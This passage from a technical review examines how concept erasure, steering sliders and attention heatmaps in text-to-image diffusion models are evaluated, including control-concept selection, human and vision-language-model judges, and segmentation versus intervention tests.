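Recognition accuracy can also miss a decline in image quality, because a tiger with a misplaced leg may still be recognisable as a tiger. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with UCE, the score for freedom from visible distortions fell from 87.7 to 72.4, as measured by an automatic metric trained on human ratings.

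### Concepts that the model already draws poorly

Bui and colleagues examined how far the damage spreads. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, and generated 500 images of each after every erasure. For an erased concept e and another concept c, the damage is

Δ(e, c) = G₀(c) − Gₑ(c)

where G₀ and Gₑ are the shares of images in which a classifier lists c among its five best guesses, before and after erasing e. If recognition of "English setter" falls from 98% to 60% after erasing "English springer" (invented numbers), the damage is 38 points. Calculating this for every pair gives a concept graph, in which each concept is a node and each Δ is the weight of an arrow from e to c.

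Most of the arrows in the graph were weak. Erasing a dog breed mainly damaged other dog breeds, and erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity did little damage to most of the 25 concepts. The graph was also asymmetric, so erasing e could damage c more or less than erasing c damaged e. An evaluator who finds that a "cat" edit doesn't damage dogs therefore still has to test whether a "dog" edit damages cats.

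"Bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) and "oboe" were exceptions. The original model produced a recognisable image of each only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts, and both got worse no matter which concept the researchers erased. They found the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "bell cote" and "projector".

One possible explanation is that the same damage reduces accuracy less when a concept starts near 100%. Suppose the classifier recognises an image when a quality score is above some threshold, and each concept's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If an edit lowers every score by 0.5, a concept that starts at 60% accuracy falls to about 40%, while one that starts at 99% falls only to about 97%. If this explanation is right, the damage may be less local than the graph suggests. Computing FID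 between the original and modified models' images could test this, because FID can detect changes that don't affect recognition.

Accepting any of the classifier's five guesses makes the test even more lenient. A picture of a generic spaniel could count as several different breeds, so the graph may also understate damage among similar concepts.

It is hard to reconcile this fairly local damage with the results of Saha and colleagues, whose methods lost 25 to 39 points on average over a wide range of prompts. Their longer prompts may explain part of the difference, since a metal car is a failure if the prompt asked for a wooden one. The experiments also used different erasure methods and settings, and these matter a great deal, as the results for UCE show:

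| Study | Accuracy on erased concepts | Accuracy on controls | Controls, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues, similar objects | 41.8% | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | 4.4% | 75.0% | about 78% |
| Saha and colleagues | 30.0% | 66.9% | 92.2% |
| Bui and colleagues, five erased at once | 0% | 23.4% | 78.0% |

UCE preserved controls best of all the methods in the first three studies and worst in the last. The claim that UCE preserves other concepts well therefore means little without the number of concepts erased, the erasure strength and the controls used.

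### Two methods from 2026

CARE tries to reduce damage to neighbours by removing only what distinguishes the target from them. AdaVD, the method it builds on, records the target's value vector t in the cross-attention layers. When a prompt's value vector resembles t, AdaVD removes the component along t. But the vector for Snoopy also contains features common to other cartoon characters. CARE collects the value vectors of a few concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix B, and replaces t with

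d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where M is the number of concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix and γ controls how strongly the method protects them. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that are prominent in the concepts to keep.

For example, let t = (1, 1), where the first number stands for cartoon features and the second for features specific to Snoopy (all numbers are invented). If BᵀB/M has 1.5 for cartoon features and zeros elsewhere, and γ = 0.5, then d = (1/2, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2). At full strength, removing t turns another character's vector from (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which loses half of the cartoon features. Removing d instead turns it into about (0.94, −0.24). Removing d from Snoopy's own vector gives about (0.71, −0.18), which keeps most of the cartoon features but loses the part specific to Snoopy.

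In the main results, CARE lowered Snoopy's CLIP score slightly more than AdaVD did (19.42 compared with 20.28) and changed all five controls less. The FID for Mickey Mouse, for example, was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD. Upman and colleagues copied the AdaVD figures from earlier work, so small gaps could come from differences in the setup. A smaller experiment gives better evidence because it compared the two methods under the same conditions, though it covers only one control, Tom Cruise. When Bruce Lee was erased, his CLIP score was 17.19 with CARE and 18.95 with AdaVD, and the FID for Tom Cruise was 6.53 with CARE and 11.72 with AdaVD.

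When erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE preserved other concepts better than AdaVD but erased Mickey less, leaving a CLIP score of 22.55 compared with AdaVD's 19.93. Setting γ to 0.05 gave the lowest FID for Tom Cruise, 4.09, because it barely erased Bruce Lee, whose score fell only from 30.77 to 29.99.

*MidSteer*, by Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), applies similar tests to steering, and so comes closer to what a slider needs. Its main experiments replace one concept with another, for example horses with motorcycles. For an activation h and a steering vector s of length 1, there is a simple way to do this:

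h′ = h − 2⟨h, s⟩s

Here ⟨h, s⟩ is the component of h along s. Subtracting this component once would erase the concept, while subtracting it twice reverses the concept. But the reversal applies in both directions, so a prompt for a motorcycle now produces a horse.

MidSteer instead looks for the map h′ = Ah + b that changes activations least on average, subject to

Cov(h′, Z_horse) = Cov(h, Z_motorcycle)

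Z_horse and Z_motorcycle are each 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise. The condition gives horses the statistical relationship to the activations that motorcycles previously had, but doesn't require motorcycles to take on the one horses had.

The researchers tested this on SDXL with 80 prompt templates and 10 seeds per concept. For controls, they chose cow, pig, dog and legislator, which lie at different distances from the concepts being switched. In the table, FID compares the steered images with those from the original model. The CLIP scores appear to use a common variant that multiplies the cosine by 250, so dividing them by 2.5 makes them comparable with the scores above.

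| | Original | Plain steering | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, motorcycle | 70.7 | 52.9 | 70.7 |
| CLIP score, cow | 72.7 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| CLIP score, legislator | 60.8 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| FID, motorcycle | – | 212.4 | 12.7 |
| FID, cow | – | 42.7 | 23.9 |
| FID, legislator | – | 24.6 | 27.2 |

Plain steering and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. If the test had included only the four unrelated controls, plain steering would have looked slightly worse than MidSteer on cows and about the same on legislators. But it failed seriously on prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the concept it was supposed to produce.

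The results are less clear for switching violence to peace. At both strengths reported in the main results, MidSteer had a higher FID than plain steering, but it also suppressed violence much more. It is fairer to compare MidSteer at strength 3 with plain steering at strength 5. MidSteer then had a lower violence score (12.5 compared with 20.8) and a lower FID (101.5 compared with 122.2), although plain steering scored higher on peace (96.5 compared with 90.5). CLIP scores on unrelated concepts stayed within about one point of the original throughout, so they did little to distinguish the methods.

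### Choosing the control concepts

These results suggest four kinds of control. For an age slider trained on people, they might be:

| Kind of control | Examples | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | doll, marble statue, chimpanzee | the slider affects things that resemble people |
| Distant concepts | bowl of fruit, mountain lake | general damage to the model |
| Weak concepts | anything the original model gets right 50–70% of the time | small losses that strong concepts hide |
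| Prompts already at the end point | "a very old man" | the slider reverses or distorts what it should produce |

Text similarity is a reasonable way to find near neighbours, but it can miss some. For example, an age slider might add rust to cars because "old" also applies to them. Sorting image pairs by LPIPS, with a few images for each of a few hundred varied prompts, also helps find such cases.

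Evaluators can easily leave out weak concepts by accident. Amara and colleagues removed concepts that the models consistently struggled to draw, which makes the remaining results easier to interpret but excludes the kind of concept that Bui and colleagues found most fragile. Concepts with accuracy near zero aren't useful either, because their accuracy can barely fall any further. The evaluator has to measure the original model's accuracy first and choose concepts from the middle of the range.

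A control, like the attributes in a side-effect test, should not be used to build the direction. When Amara and colleagues added tigers and similar animals to the list of concepts that the erasure method is meant to preserve, images of those animals improved, but some distortions remained and cats began to reappear. Adding unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not prevent the distortions. If tigers are on the list, lynxes would be a better control than tigers.

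The evaluator should report each kind of control separately, because an average over mostly distant concepts can hide the loss of a neighbour. Suppose there are 12 controls, each with an accuracy of 95% before the edit. Afterwards, 11 distant controls are at 94% and one neighbour is at 25% (invented numbers). The average loss is

(11 × 1 + 1 × 70) / 12 = 6.75 points

A mild loss on every control could produce the same average. With 49 distant controls and one neighbour, the average loss would be only 2.4 points. The damage was similarly uneven when Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with Receler. Accuracy stayed at 100% for hot air balloons and houses but fell by an average of 75 points for lynxes, tigers and panthers.

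Reporting the worst control as well as the average solves this problem, but the worst score is partly luck. With 12 controls, 10 images each and a true accuracy of 95%, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one control will score 80% or lower even if the edit did nothing. The evaluator should therefore generate a few hundred images of the worst control with new seeds and report the score from those.

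## Using people and vision-language models as judges

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from neural networks such as CLIP or an attribute classifier. These networks can miss changes that people notice, and their scores can shift because of changes too subtle for people to see. The usual check is to ask people directly, but this is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore also put the same questions to a vision-language model, whose answers need to be checked against people's answers.

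### Designing a human study

Raters of an age slider need to judge separately whether the person looks older and whether everything else has stayed the same. If a study asks only which edit is better, one rater may pick the picture with more wrinkles and another the picture with the less altered background. The result won't show whether the slider is good at changing age or at preserving the rest of the image.

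To measure the change in age, a rater can compare the edited and unedited images side by side and choose "left looks older", "right looks older" or "no clear difference". The images should be randomly assigned to left and right, and the rater should not know which image was edited, by which method or at what strength. Strengths should also appear in random order, because someone who sees a face at strengths 1, 2 and 3 in sequence will expect it to keep ageing.

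Giving raters a "no clear difference" option can change the result a lot. Suppose raters compare two age sliders, A and B, and A's image looks older in 40% of pairs, B's looks older in 10%, and nobody can tell in the other 50% (invented numbers). If raters have to choose, they guess on that last group, and A's win rate is 65% if the guesses split evenly. If ties are allowed but then dropped from the analysis, A's win rate is 80%. Only reporting all three percentages shows that raters couldn't tell the sliders apart in half the pairs.

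Side effects are easier to judge through separate questions about whether the person, the clothes and the background are the same. These questions belong in a separate stage or with different raters, because someone who has just noticed a changed background may judge the ageing edit more harshly. Including some pairs of identical images also helps. If raters report a changed background in 8% of identical pairs, the same rate for edited pairs is no evidence of a side effect.

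Individual raters make mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right in about 90% of two-way choices. Answers from one rater, or about one prompt, also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 answers from 20 people contain less information than 1,000 answers from 1,000 people. The analysis can allow for this with a model such as

log[P / (1 − P)] = β + u_rater + v_prompt

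where P is the probability that a rater says the edited image looks older, β is the typical effect, and u and v are offsets for particular raters and prompts. A simpler alternative is a bootstrap that resamples both raters and prompts.

### Cohen's kappa and the cross-modal steering study

Zeng and colleagues took most of these precautions when they tested whether steering had changed one of eight concepts, such as age, emotion or size. They used 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs, 10 for each concept in each of four settings. Each pair had three independent reviews. The reviewers did not know the steering strength, the layers or which output was steered. They saw the two outputs in random order and said which showed more of one named pole of the concept, such as "happy", or that the two were tied. The majority answer counted, and the researchers settled three-way splits at random.

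The named pole was also chosen at random, so it matched the direction of steering only about half the time. This means a rater can't score well just by spotting the steered image. For example, if steering leaves odd textures and a rater always picks the image that has them, the rater will be right when the named pole is the one steering aimed at and wrong when it is the opposite, for a score of about 50%.

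The researchers gave the same task to a model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and compared its answers with the human majority using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction matters most when one answer dominates. If two raters each say "older" for 90% of pairs, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

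Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 between the judge and the majority. If chance agreement was one half, raw agreement was 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.81, so they disagreed on about one pair in five. Chance agreement may have been lower because there were three possible answers. If it was one third, raw agreement would be about 75%.

The paper does not report how often people disagree with each other, so it is unclear whether 0.62 is good. One could compare each reviewer with the other two, then compare the judge with the same two. If the reviewers agreed with each other no more often than the judge agreed with them, the task would be ambiguous and a better judge would hardly help.

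The figure also averages results for text and images. Two of the four settings produced text, which leaves 20 image pairs per concept. With 81% raw agreement, a kappa from 20 pairs has a 95% interval of about ±0.34, too wide to show whether the judge is reliable for age but unreliable for size. The study also tested only judgments about the concept, so it provides no evidence on whether the judge can detect side effects.

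### Ties in the HyperTransport study

*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni et al., 2026) uses people to compare two ways of adding a style or setting, such as "ukiyo-e" or "underwater", to a generated image. The paper's own method is a small network that takes the concept's CLIP embedding and outputs a change to the image generator's activations. The other method is to ask for the concept in the prompt. The paper tests both on two generators that produce an image in one step, DMD2 and Nitro-1-PixArt.

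Nineteen people took part in two stages. In the first, each person judged 30 single images, answering yes or no to whether the objects, actions, relationships and counts matched the prompt, regardless of style. In the second, each person saw 15 pairs of images, one from each method, in random order. Each pair appeared with the concept's name, its definition and up to three example images. Participants were asked which image better displayed the concept and could answer "Image 1", "Image 2", "both" or "none".

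Of the 285 answers in the second stage, 95 (33%) favoured HyperTransport, 40 (14%) favoured prompting and 150 (53%) were "both" or "none". The headline result, that people preferred HyperTransport 70.4% of the time, is based only on the 135 answers that favoured one method.

The researchers also tried counting ties as half a win for each method. This lowers the preference to 65.4% if only "both" counts as a tie, and to 59.6% if "none" does as well. The first of these figures reveals roughly how many answers were "both". If that number is B, then

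(95 + B/2) / (135 + B) = 0.654

which gives a B of about 44 and leaves about 106 answers of "none". So in more than a third of comparisons, people thought that neither image displayed the concept well. For someone deciding whether to use either method, this may matter more than which one won.

The paper's confidence interval for the 70.4% runs from 63.0% to 77.8%, about what 135 independent answers would give. But only 19 people gave the answers, about seven each. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (7.1 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.61, and the interval would widen to about 61% to 80%, which would still put HyperTransport ahead. The study provides little evidence of how much people agreed, because it drew its pairs from a pool of 450 and most pairs got one answer or none.

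Judging prompt match and the concept in separate stages was worthwhile. People accepted 54.7% of the prompting images as matching the prompt but only 41.8% of the HyperTransport images. In 60 pairs, only the prompting image matched, yet people preferred HyperTransport for the concept in 22 of them and prompting in 10. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The steered image has plenty of style, but the microscope from the original picture is missing.

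However, matching the prompt is a much weaker requirement than leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The raters did not see the unedited image, so an edit that changed a face or the background would pass as long as the right objects were present. They also did not rate unedited images in the first stage, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from the generators.

### What the slider studies asked

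The two user studies in *Concept Sliders* assessed image quality. For the "fix hands" slider, Gandikota and colleagues had an odd number of raters label each image as having misplaced or distorted fingers, the wrong number of fingers, or no fault. For the "repair" slider, raters saw the original and edited images side by side, in random order. They could not declare a tie and had to give a written reason for their choice.

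Requiring a reason discourages careless answers, but filtering on those reasons may have affected the result. The researchers removed responses with generic reasons such as "more realistic", which reduced the number of pairs from 300 to 250. People are probably most likely to give a vague reason when they see little difference, so the filter may have removed many of the closest comparisons. The 80.39% preference for the slider is described as a share of pairs in the main text but as a share of raters in the supplement. No whole number of pairs out of 250 or 300 gives 80.39%, so it is probably a share of individual ratings.

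Raters in the *Concept Sliders* user study answered no questions about image content, although the paper's introduction says the study showed that the sliders improve realism "without altering image content". The raters also did not judge whether a slider for a named concept, such as age, had changed that concept.

In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota and colleagues asked people which of two grids of images was more diverse, useful or creative. Against the fast version of SDXL that the sliders were trained on, grids made with the discovered sliders won 72.4% of comparisons for diversity, 66.0% for usefulness and 68.1% for creativity. Against ordinary SDXL, they won 65.3%, 61.2% and 59.2%, which match 32, 30 and 29 wins out of 49. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but with 49 comparisons, the confidence interval for creativity would run from about 45% to 73%, which includes 50%, or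 no preference.

A separate study of art styles used 1,000 pairs of nine-image grids. On the project page, Gandikota and colleagues write that 72% of participants found the style controls more useful than traditional methods. However, the paper describes people comparing finished images rather than using the controls.

These questions suit a tool for exploring what a model can draw, but they don't test individual sliders. Since a language model wrote the labels, a more direct test would show raters several seed-paired examples from one slider and ask them to pick its label from a list of five, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

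### Instructing a vision-language judge

A judge's answers depend on its instructions. Zeng and colleagues told their judge to choose an output only if it "clearly and obviously" showed more of the concept, and otherwise to answer "tie". They also told it to ignore quality and gave it ten example pairs on which the human reviewers had agreed. The correct answers for these pairs were spread evenly over the steered output, the unsteered output and a tie.

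This high threshold suits a claim that steering has visibly changed a concept. It would be a poor choice for measuring side effects, because the judge would call a slight change in skin tone a tie and the slider would appear more specific than it is. It would also be a poor choice for testing a slider at its lowest strengths, where the intended changes are small.

Each pair scores 1 if the judge picks the correct output and 0 if it picks the other one or answers "tie". If steering has no visible effect, a judge that always answers "tie" will average 0, while one that always guesses will average about 0.5. Running the judge on random directions would show what score to expect when the concept hasn't changed.

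The answer format can affect a model's ratings. To check whether steering had damaged the images, Zeng and colleagues first asked a vision-language model to rate them on a numerical scale, but it rated nearly every image 1. They then replaced the numbers with "intact", "partly broken" and "broken". On this scale, average image quality was still about 90% of its unsteered level at a steering strength where the concept score was over 90% of its maximum. "Intact" means only that an image has no obvious defects, so an intact image can still show a different person from the unsteered one.

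Judges can also favour an image because of its position. Maiorca and colleagues used InternVL2.5-26B as a judge in the same two stages as their human study. It made each comparison twice, with the images swapped the second time, and they kept a preference only if it picked the same image both times. This rule would exclude every preference from a judge that always chose the image on the left.

Swapping the images' positions removes the advantage of a position but not the effect of guessing. Suppose a judge sees no difference between two images and picks the left one 60% of the time, independently in each run. The judge will pick image A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and image B both times with the same probability, so 48% of such pairs will show an apparently consistent preference. Neither method benefits on average, but ties will look rarer than they are. Maiorca and colleagues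 combined contradictory answers with genuine ties, which hides how strong the position bias was. Reporting the two separately would take no extra work.

A slider makes it easy to test whether a model judge misses small changes, because the evaluator controls the strength of the edit. In an invented example, people notice ageing in 60% of pairs at strength 0.5 and 95% at strength 2, while the model detects it in 25% and 95%. The model is adequate for judging strong edits but not weak ones, and a single agreement figure over all strengths would hide this. The evaluator can test whether the model misses side effects in the same way, by making small, known changes to skin tone or background.

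### How well automatic scores match human ratings

The HyperTransport study allows a rough comparison between people and a vision-language model as judges. The first two rows of the table give the share of images accepted as matching the prompt. The last two rows give the share of comparisons each method won; neither method won the rest.

| | People: prompting | People: HyperTransport | Judge: prompting | Judge: HyperTransport |
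|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches prompt, DMD2 | 57.7% | 43.7% | 83.1% | 70.1% |
| Matches prompt, Nitro | 51.7% | 39.9% | 82.7% | 71.1% |
| Shows concept better, DMD2 | 13.4% | 31.7% | 20.5% | 46.7% |
| Shows concept better, Nitro | 14.7% | 35.0% | 22.8% | 38.8% |

The judge ranked the methods as people did on both questions. The gaps in the first two rows were also very similar for people (14.0 and 11.8 points) and the judge (13.0 and 11.6). But the judge's acceptance rates were 25 to 31 points higher than people's, so they can't be used to estimate how often people would accept an image.

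The judge's agreement with people on individual images must also be limited. For prompting on DMD2, even if the judge accepted every image that people accepted, it would still have accepted another 25% of all images that people rejected, so raw agreement could not exceed about 75% and kappa could not exceed about 0.43. These limits assume that the images people saw were representative of the full set.

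The judge also picked a winner more often than people did (in 67% and 62% of comparisons, against 45% and 50%). It may have been too willing to see a difference, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the judge compared only pairs in which it had accepted both images, while people compared all of theirs. Running the judge on the same 285 comparisons as people would show whether it was too willing.

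CLIP scores ranked HyperTransport above prompting, as people did, but were a poor guide to the size of the difference. On DMD2, the average score against the concept was 0.280 for HyperTransport and 0.262 for prompting. On Nitro, the scores were 0.266 and 0.261. HyperTransport's lead was more than three times as large on DMD2, yet on each generator, 70% of the people who chose a winner chose HyperTransport. Each of those shares has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a moderate difference between the generators could have gone undetected. The human result is valuable because HyperTransport takes CLIP embeddings as input, which could give it an advantage on a CLIP-based score.

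Shared origins are a concern for the other judge as well. Gemini models edited most of the image pairs from which Zeng and colleagues built their image-derived vectors, and another Gemini model judged the results. If these models share an exaggerated idea of what "old" looks like, the judge could reward it. As a further check, the researchers measured how close each image x was to two reference edits of the same scene, one towards each pole:

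pole score = 100 · d(x, R₋) / [d(x, R₊) + d(x, R₋)]

Here R₊ and R₋ are the reference edits and d is DreamSim, a measure of visual distance learned from human similarity judgements. An image at distance 0.3 from the "old" reference and 0.5 from the "young" one scores 62.5. The score rose with strength for concepts that the judge rated as changed, and stayed at 50 for left–right position, which steering barely changed. In one model, Liquid, the scores for size and depth were above 50 at every strength but did not rise, so a test at a single strength would have made steering look successful. A Gemini model also made the reference edits, so the check is only partly independent.

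None of these comparisons is a correlation across individual images. Maiorca and colleagues write that CLIP-based measures are known to diverge from human perception, but they don't measure how far. The closest figures are the rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 that Bartkowiak and colleagues found for image similarity. Their human ratings concern whether an object is still the same one, so they don't show how well ΔCLIP tracks a change in age.

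A metric's correlation with human ratings on ordinary generated images would probably overstate how well it measures a slider's effect. Suppose CLIP scores against "old person" have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings of age in a collection that includes both children and pensioners. Much of that correlation could come from easy distinctions between the two groups. In a seed-paired comparison, the person is nearly the same in both images, so the metric has to detect a much smaller difference.

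Two other kinds of automatic score need the same caution. Question-answering metrics turn a prompt into questions, such as "Is there a dog?", and count how many a vision-language model answers correctly. Like other yes/no questions, these can miss gradual changes in age. Preference models are trained on people's choices between images, which often reflect overall appeal, so they may give a high score to a slider that improves the lighting but barely changes the person's age.

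To validate any of these scores for a slider, an evaluator can have people rate how much the named concept changes in a hundred or more seed-paired images at several strengths, then correlate their ratings with the change in the score. The evaluator should compute the correlation separately for each concept and, if there is enough data, for each strength. Splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings shows how consistent the human ratings are. If the two groups correlate at only 0.7, a score that correlates with the human ratings at 0.6 performs fairly well.

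## Testing attention heatmaps against object masks and against interventions

The tests described so far compare an edited image with the original. An attention heatmap doesn't edit anything, so researchers test it in other ways. Most published tests check whether the bright region for a word covers the matching object. A few remove the word, or block attention to it, and check whether the image changes as expected from the heatmap. A heatmap that outlines an object almost perfectly can still poorly predict how removing the word changes the image.

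### How DAAM builds a heatmap

Stable Diffusion doesn't produce a single attention map per word. It has cross-attention layers at several resolutions, each layer has several heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation with their own weights), and all of them run again at every denoising step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into one per word. Their method, DAAM, has four steps:

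1. While the model generates an image, record how much attention each position pays to the word, in every cross-attention layer, head and denoising step.
2. Enlarge each of these small maps to the size of the image by interpolation.
3. Add up the enlarged maps F̃ at each position (x, y): D(x, y) = Σ F̃(x, y), where the sum runs over all heads, layers and steps.
4. To get a yes/no mask, keep the positions where D(x, y) ≥ τ · max D, with τ between 0 and 1.

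The threshold is relative to each word's own maximum, so the mask doesn't show how much attention the word received. Suppose the total for "hat" peaks at 50 and the total for "with" peaks at 2 (invented numbers). At τ = 0.4, the mask for "hat" contains every position with a total of at least 20, and the mask for "with" contains every position with a total of at least 0.8. If each coloured map is also scaled to its own maximum, the two look equally bright. Printing the maximum beside each map makes the difference visible.

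Tang and colleagues wanted to know how a word influences parts of the image. The most direct test is to change the input and see how the image changes, but in their pilot experiments even minor changes produced very different images. They also ruled out gradients, which would have needed a backward pass through the network for every pixel and every step. Adding up attention weights needs only the run that generates the image, but it assumes that attention reflects influence.

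### Scoring a heatmap against an object mask

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). If A is the set of pixels in the heatmap's mask and B is the set of pixels that belong to the object, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an object covers 20 squares of a 10 × 10 grid, the heatmap marks 25 squares, and 15 squares are in both. The union has 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 squares, so the IoU is 15/30 = 50%. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU over objects or categories.

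A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, here 20%. This is a useful baseline because large objects raise every method's score.

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had generated from photograph captions, and on 100 more from captions with the nouns swapped at random. They outlined the objects by hand. At τ = 0.4, DAAM had an mIoU of 60.7% on the first set and 58.3% on the second, compared with about 20% for marking the whole image as the object. The two scores were close, so DAAM was not just relying on familiar scenes.

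Verbs and adjectives have no outline to compare with a heatmap, so the researchers had three people rate each map on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". They drew 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech. The raters saw the image, the prompt and the heatmap, and judged how well the highlighting reflected the word. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". These ratings measure how plausible the maps look, because the raters could not know which pixels a word such as "running" had affected.

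### ConceptAttention

FLUX and other diffusion transformers process the prompt and the image together in one attention operation. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to make heatmaps for these models by comparing the outputs of the attention layers instead of the attention weights.

The user supplies a list of one-word concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "background". The text encoder turns each into a vector, which passes through the transformer alongside the prompt and uses the weights that normally process prompt words. At each layer, the concept vectors attend to the image positions and to each other, but the prompt and the image cannot attend to the concepts. The generated image is therefore the same with or without them. If oₓ is the attention output at an image position and o_c is the output for concept c, the score is

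φ(x, c) = exp(oₓ · o_c) / Σ exp(oₓ · o_c′)

where the sum runs over all concepts c′ on the list. The scores at each position add up to 1. Helbling and colleagues averaged them over the last 10 of the 18 layers that keep separate streams for text and image.

For example, if the products at one position are 4 for "dragon", 2 for "sky" and 1 for "background", the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding "lizard" with a product of 4 would lower the score for "dragon" to 0.46, even if the new concept didn't change the other vectors. Papers that show a ConceptAttention map therefore need to include its list of concepts.

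The researchers tested the method on photographs by encoding each one, adding a medium amount of noise, and passing it through the model with the concept list in place. They also gave each method the correct class name, so the methods only had to locate the object, not recognise it. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

| Heatmap | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
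|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

ConceptAttention had the highest score on all three sets. The comparison with FLUX's own attention weights is the most informative, because DAAM's result also reflects the older SDXL model. Much of the advantage comes from letting the concepts attend to each other. Without this, the score on ImageNet-Segmentation fell from 71.0% to 62.0%.

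DAAM's 11.0% on images with several classes may exaggerate how badly its maps locate objects. That test assigned each position to the concept with the highest score. If one word receives more attention than the others across the whole image, the test will assign almost every position to it, even if the other words' maps have the right shape.

### Why a good mask is not an explanation

A segmentation score measures how well a word's heatmap locates an object. It doesn't show that the word caused the object to appear, because a method can locate the object without any information about how the model made the image.

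In published comparisons, CLIPSeg, a segmentation network, scored 71.6% on the images for which DAAM scored 60.7%. By this measure CLIPSeg's masks are the better heatmaps, but they provide no evidence about Stable Diffusion's computation, because CLIPSeg's only inputs are the finished picture and the name of the object. The attention maps of DINO, an image-recognition network that generates nothing and takes no text, also scored higher than DAAM's on both sets of photographs where they were compared.

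ConceptAttention raises the same issue by design, because its concepts cannot influence the image and a user can request a map for a word that is not in the prompt. If the prompt is "a dragon on a hill" and the "sky" map lights up above the hill, the map shows that the model's internal vectors distinguish sky from the rest of the picture. But the word "sky" cannot have affected the image, because it was not in the prompt.

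A heatmap can also match an object mask poorly because the word really does affect pixels outside the object. Tang and colleagues found that the heatmaps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they described. When they kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed. A broad adjective heatmap would score badly against the noun's object mask, although it may show the adjective's effect fairly accurately.

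### Dropping a word from the prompt

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, compared attention maps with a measure based on the model's noise predictions. Let c be the full prompt and c₋ the same prompt without the word of interest. Their measure is

I(word) = ½ ∫ E ‖ε̂(xₜ, c, t) − ε̂(xₜ, c₋, t)‖² dλ

where E is the average over random noise and λ = log[ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ)] is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. In practice, one adds noise to an image, predicts the noise with and without the word, squares the difference, and repeats this at many noise levels. Keeping the squared difference at each position separate, instead of adding them up, gives a heatmap. The method doesn't use attention weights, so it works with any network that predicts noise.

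The formula estimates conditional mutual information, which is how much a word tells the model about the image once it has the rest of the prompt. To see why, write a for the prediction without the word, b for the prediction with it, and ε for the true noise. The word's value is the reduction in squared error, and a little algebra gives

‖ε − a‖² − ‖ε − b‖² = ‖a − b‖² + 2(ε − b) · (b − a)

For the best possible noise predictor, the last term averages to zero. Otherwise, the leftover error ε − b would be partly predictable, and a better predictor could reduce it. This leaves ‖a − b‖², the squared change in the prediction. For a single value with ε = −0.40, a = −0.30 and b = −0.38 (invented numbers), the error falls by 0.0100 − 0.0004 = 0.0096, while the squared change is 0.0064. The two can differ in any one case but agree on average. For real networks, which are imperfect predictors, the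 agreement is approximate.

Kong and colleagues first used both kinds of map to find objects in 6,927 pairs of photographs and captions, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then ran a removal test on 100 pairs, converting each photograph into the starting noise that regenerates it under its full caption, leaving one word out of the caption, and generating the image again. They calculated the L2 distance between the images (the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values) and correlated it with each measure.

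| | Attention (DAAM) | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU, 50 steps | 34.5% | 32.3% |
| mIoU, 200 steps | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| Correlation with the change, whole image | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with the change, pixel by pixel | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Attention was slightly better at finding the object, but the information measure was better at predicting how much an edit would change the image. Anyone comparing the two methods only against object masks would have picked the worse one for predicting the effect of an edit.

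For example, in a photograph of a woman in a hospital bed, the attention map for "bed" highlights the bed. But removing "bed" from the caption changes almost nothing, because the model already puts a patient in a hospital on a bed. The information measure for "bed" is low, which correctly predicts the result in this case. In another example, "airplane" adds little to a caption that already contains "turboprop".

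The overall evidence for the information measure is weaker than these examples suggest. Its correlation with how much the images changed is 0.34, compared with 0.24 for attention, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation and attention for about 6%. With 100 images, the 95% intervals for these correlations are roughly 0.15 to 0.50 and 0.05 to 0.42. The lead of 0.10 could therefore be due to chance, unless the two measures are very closely correlated with each other. The paper reports much smaller margins of about ±0.01, but these probably describe something other than the choice of images. When the comparison is made pixel by pixel, the gap is only 0.06.

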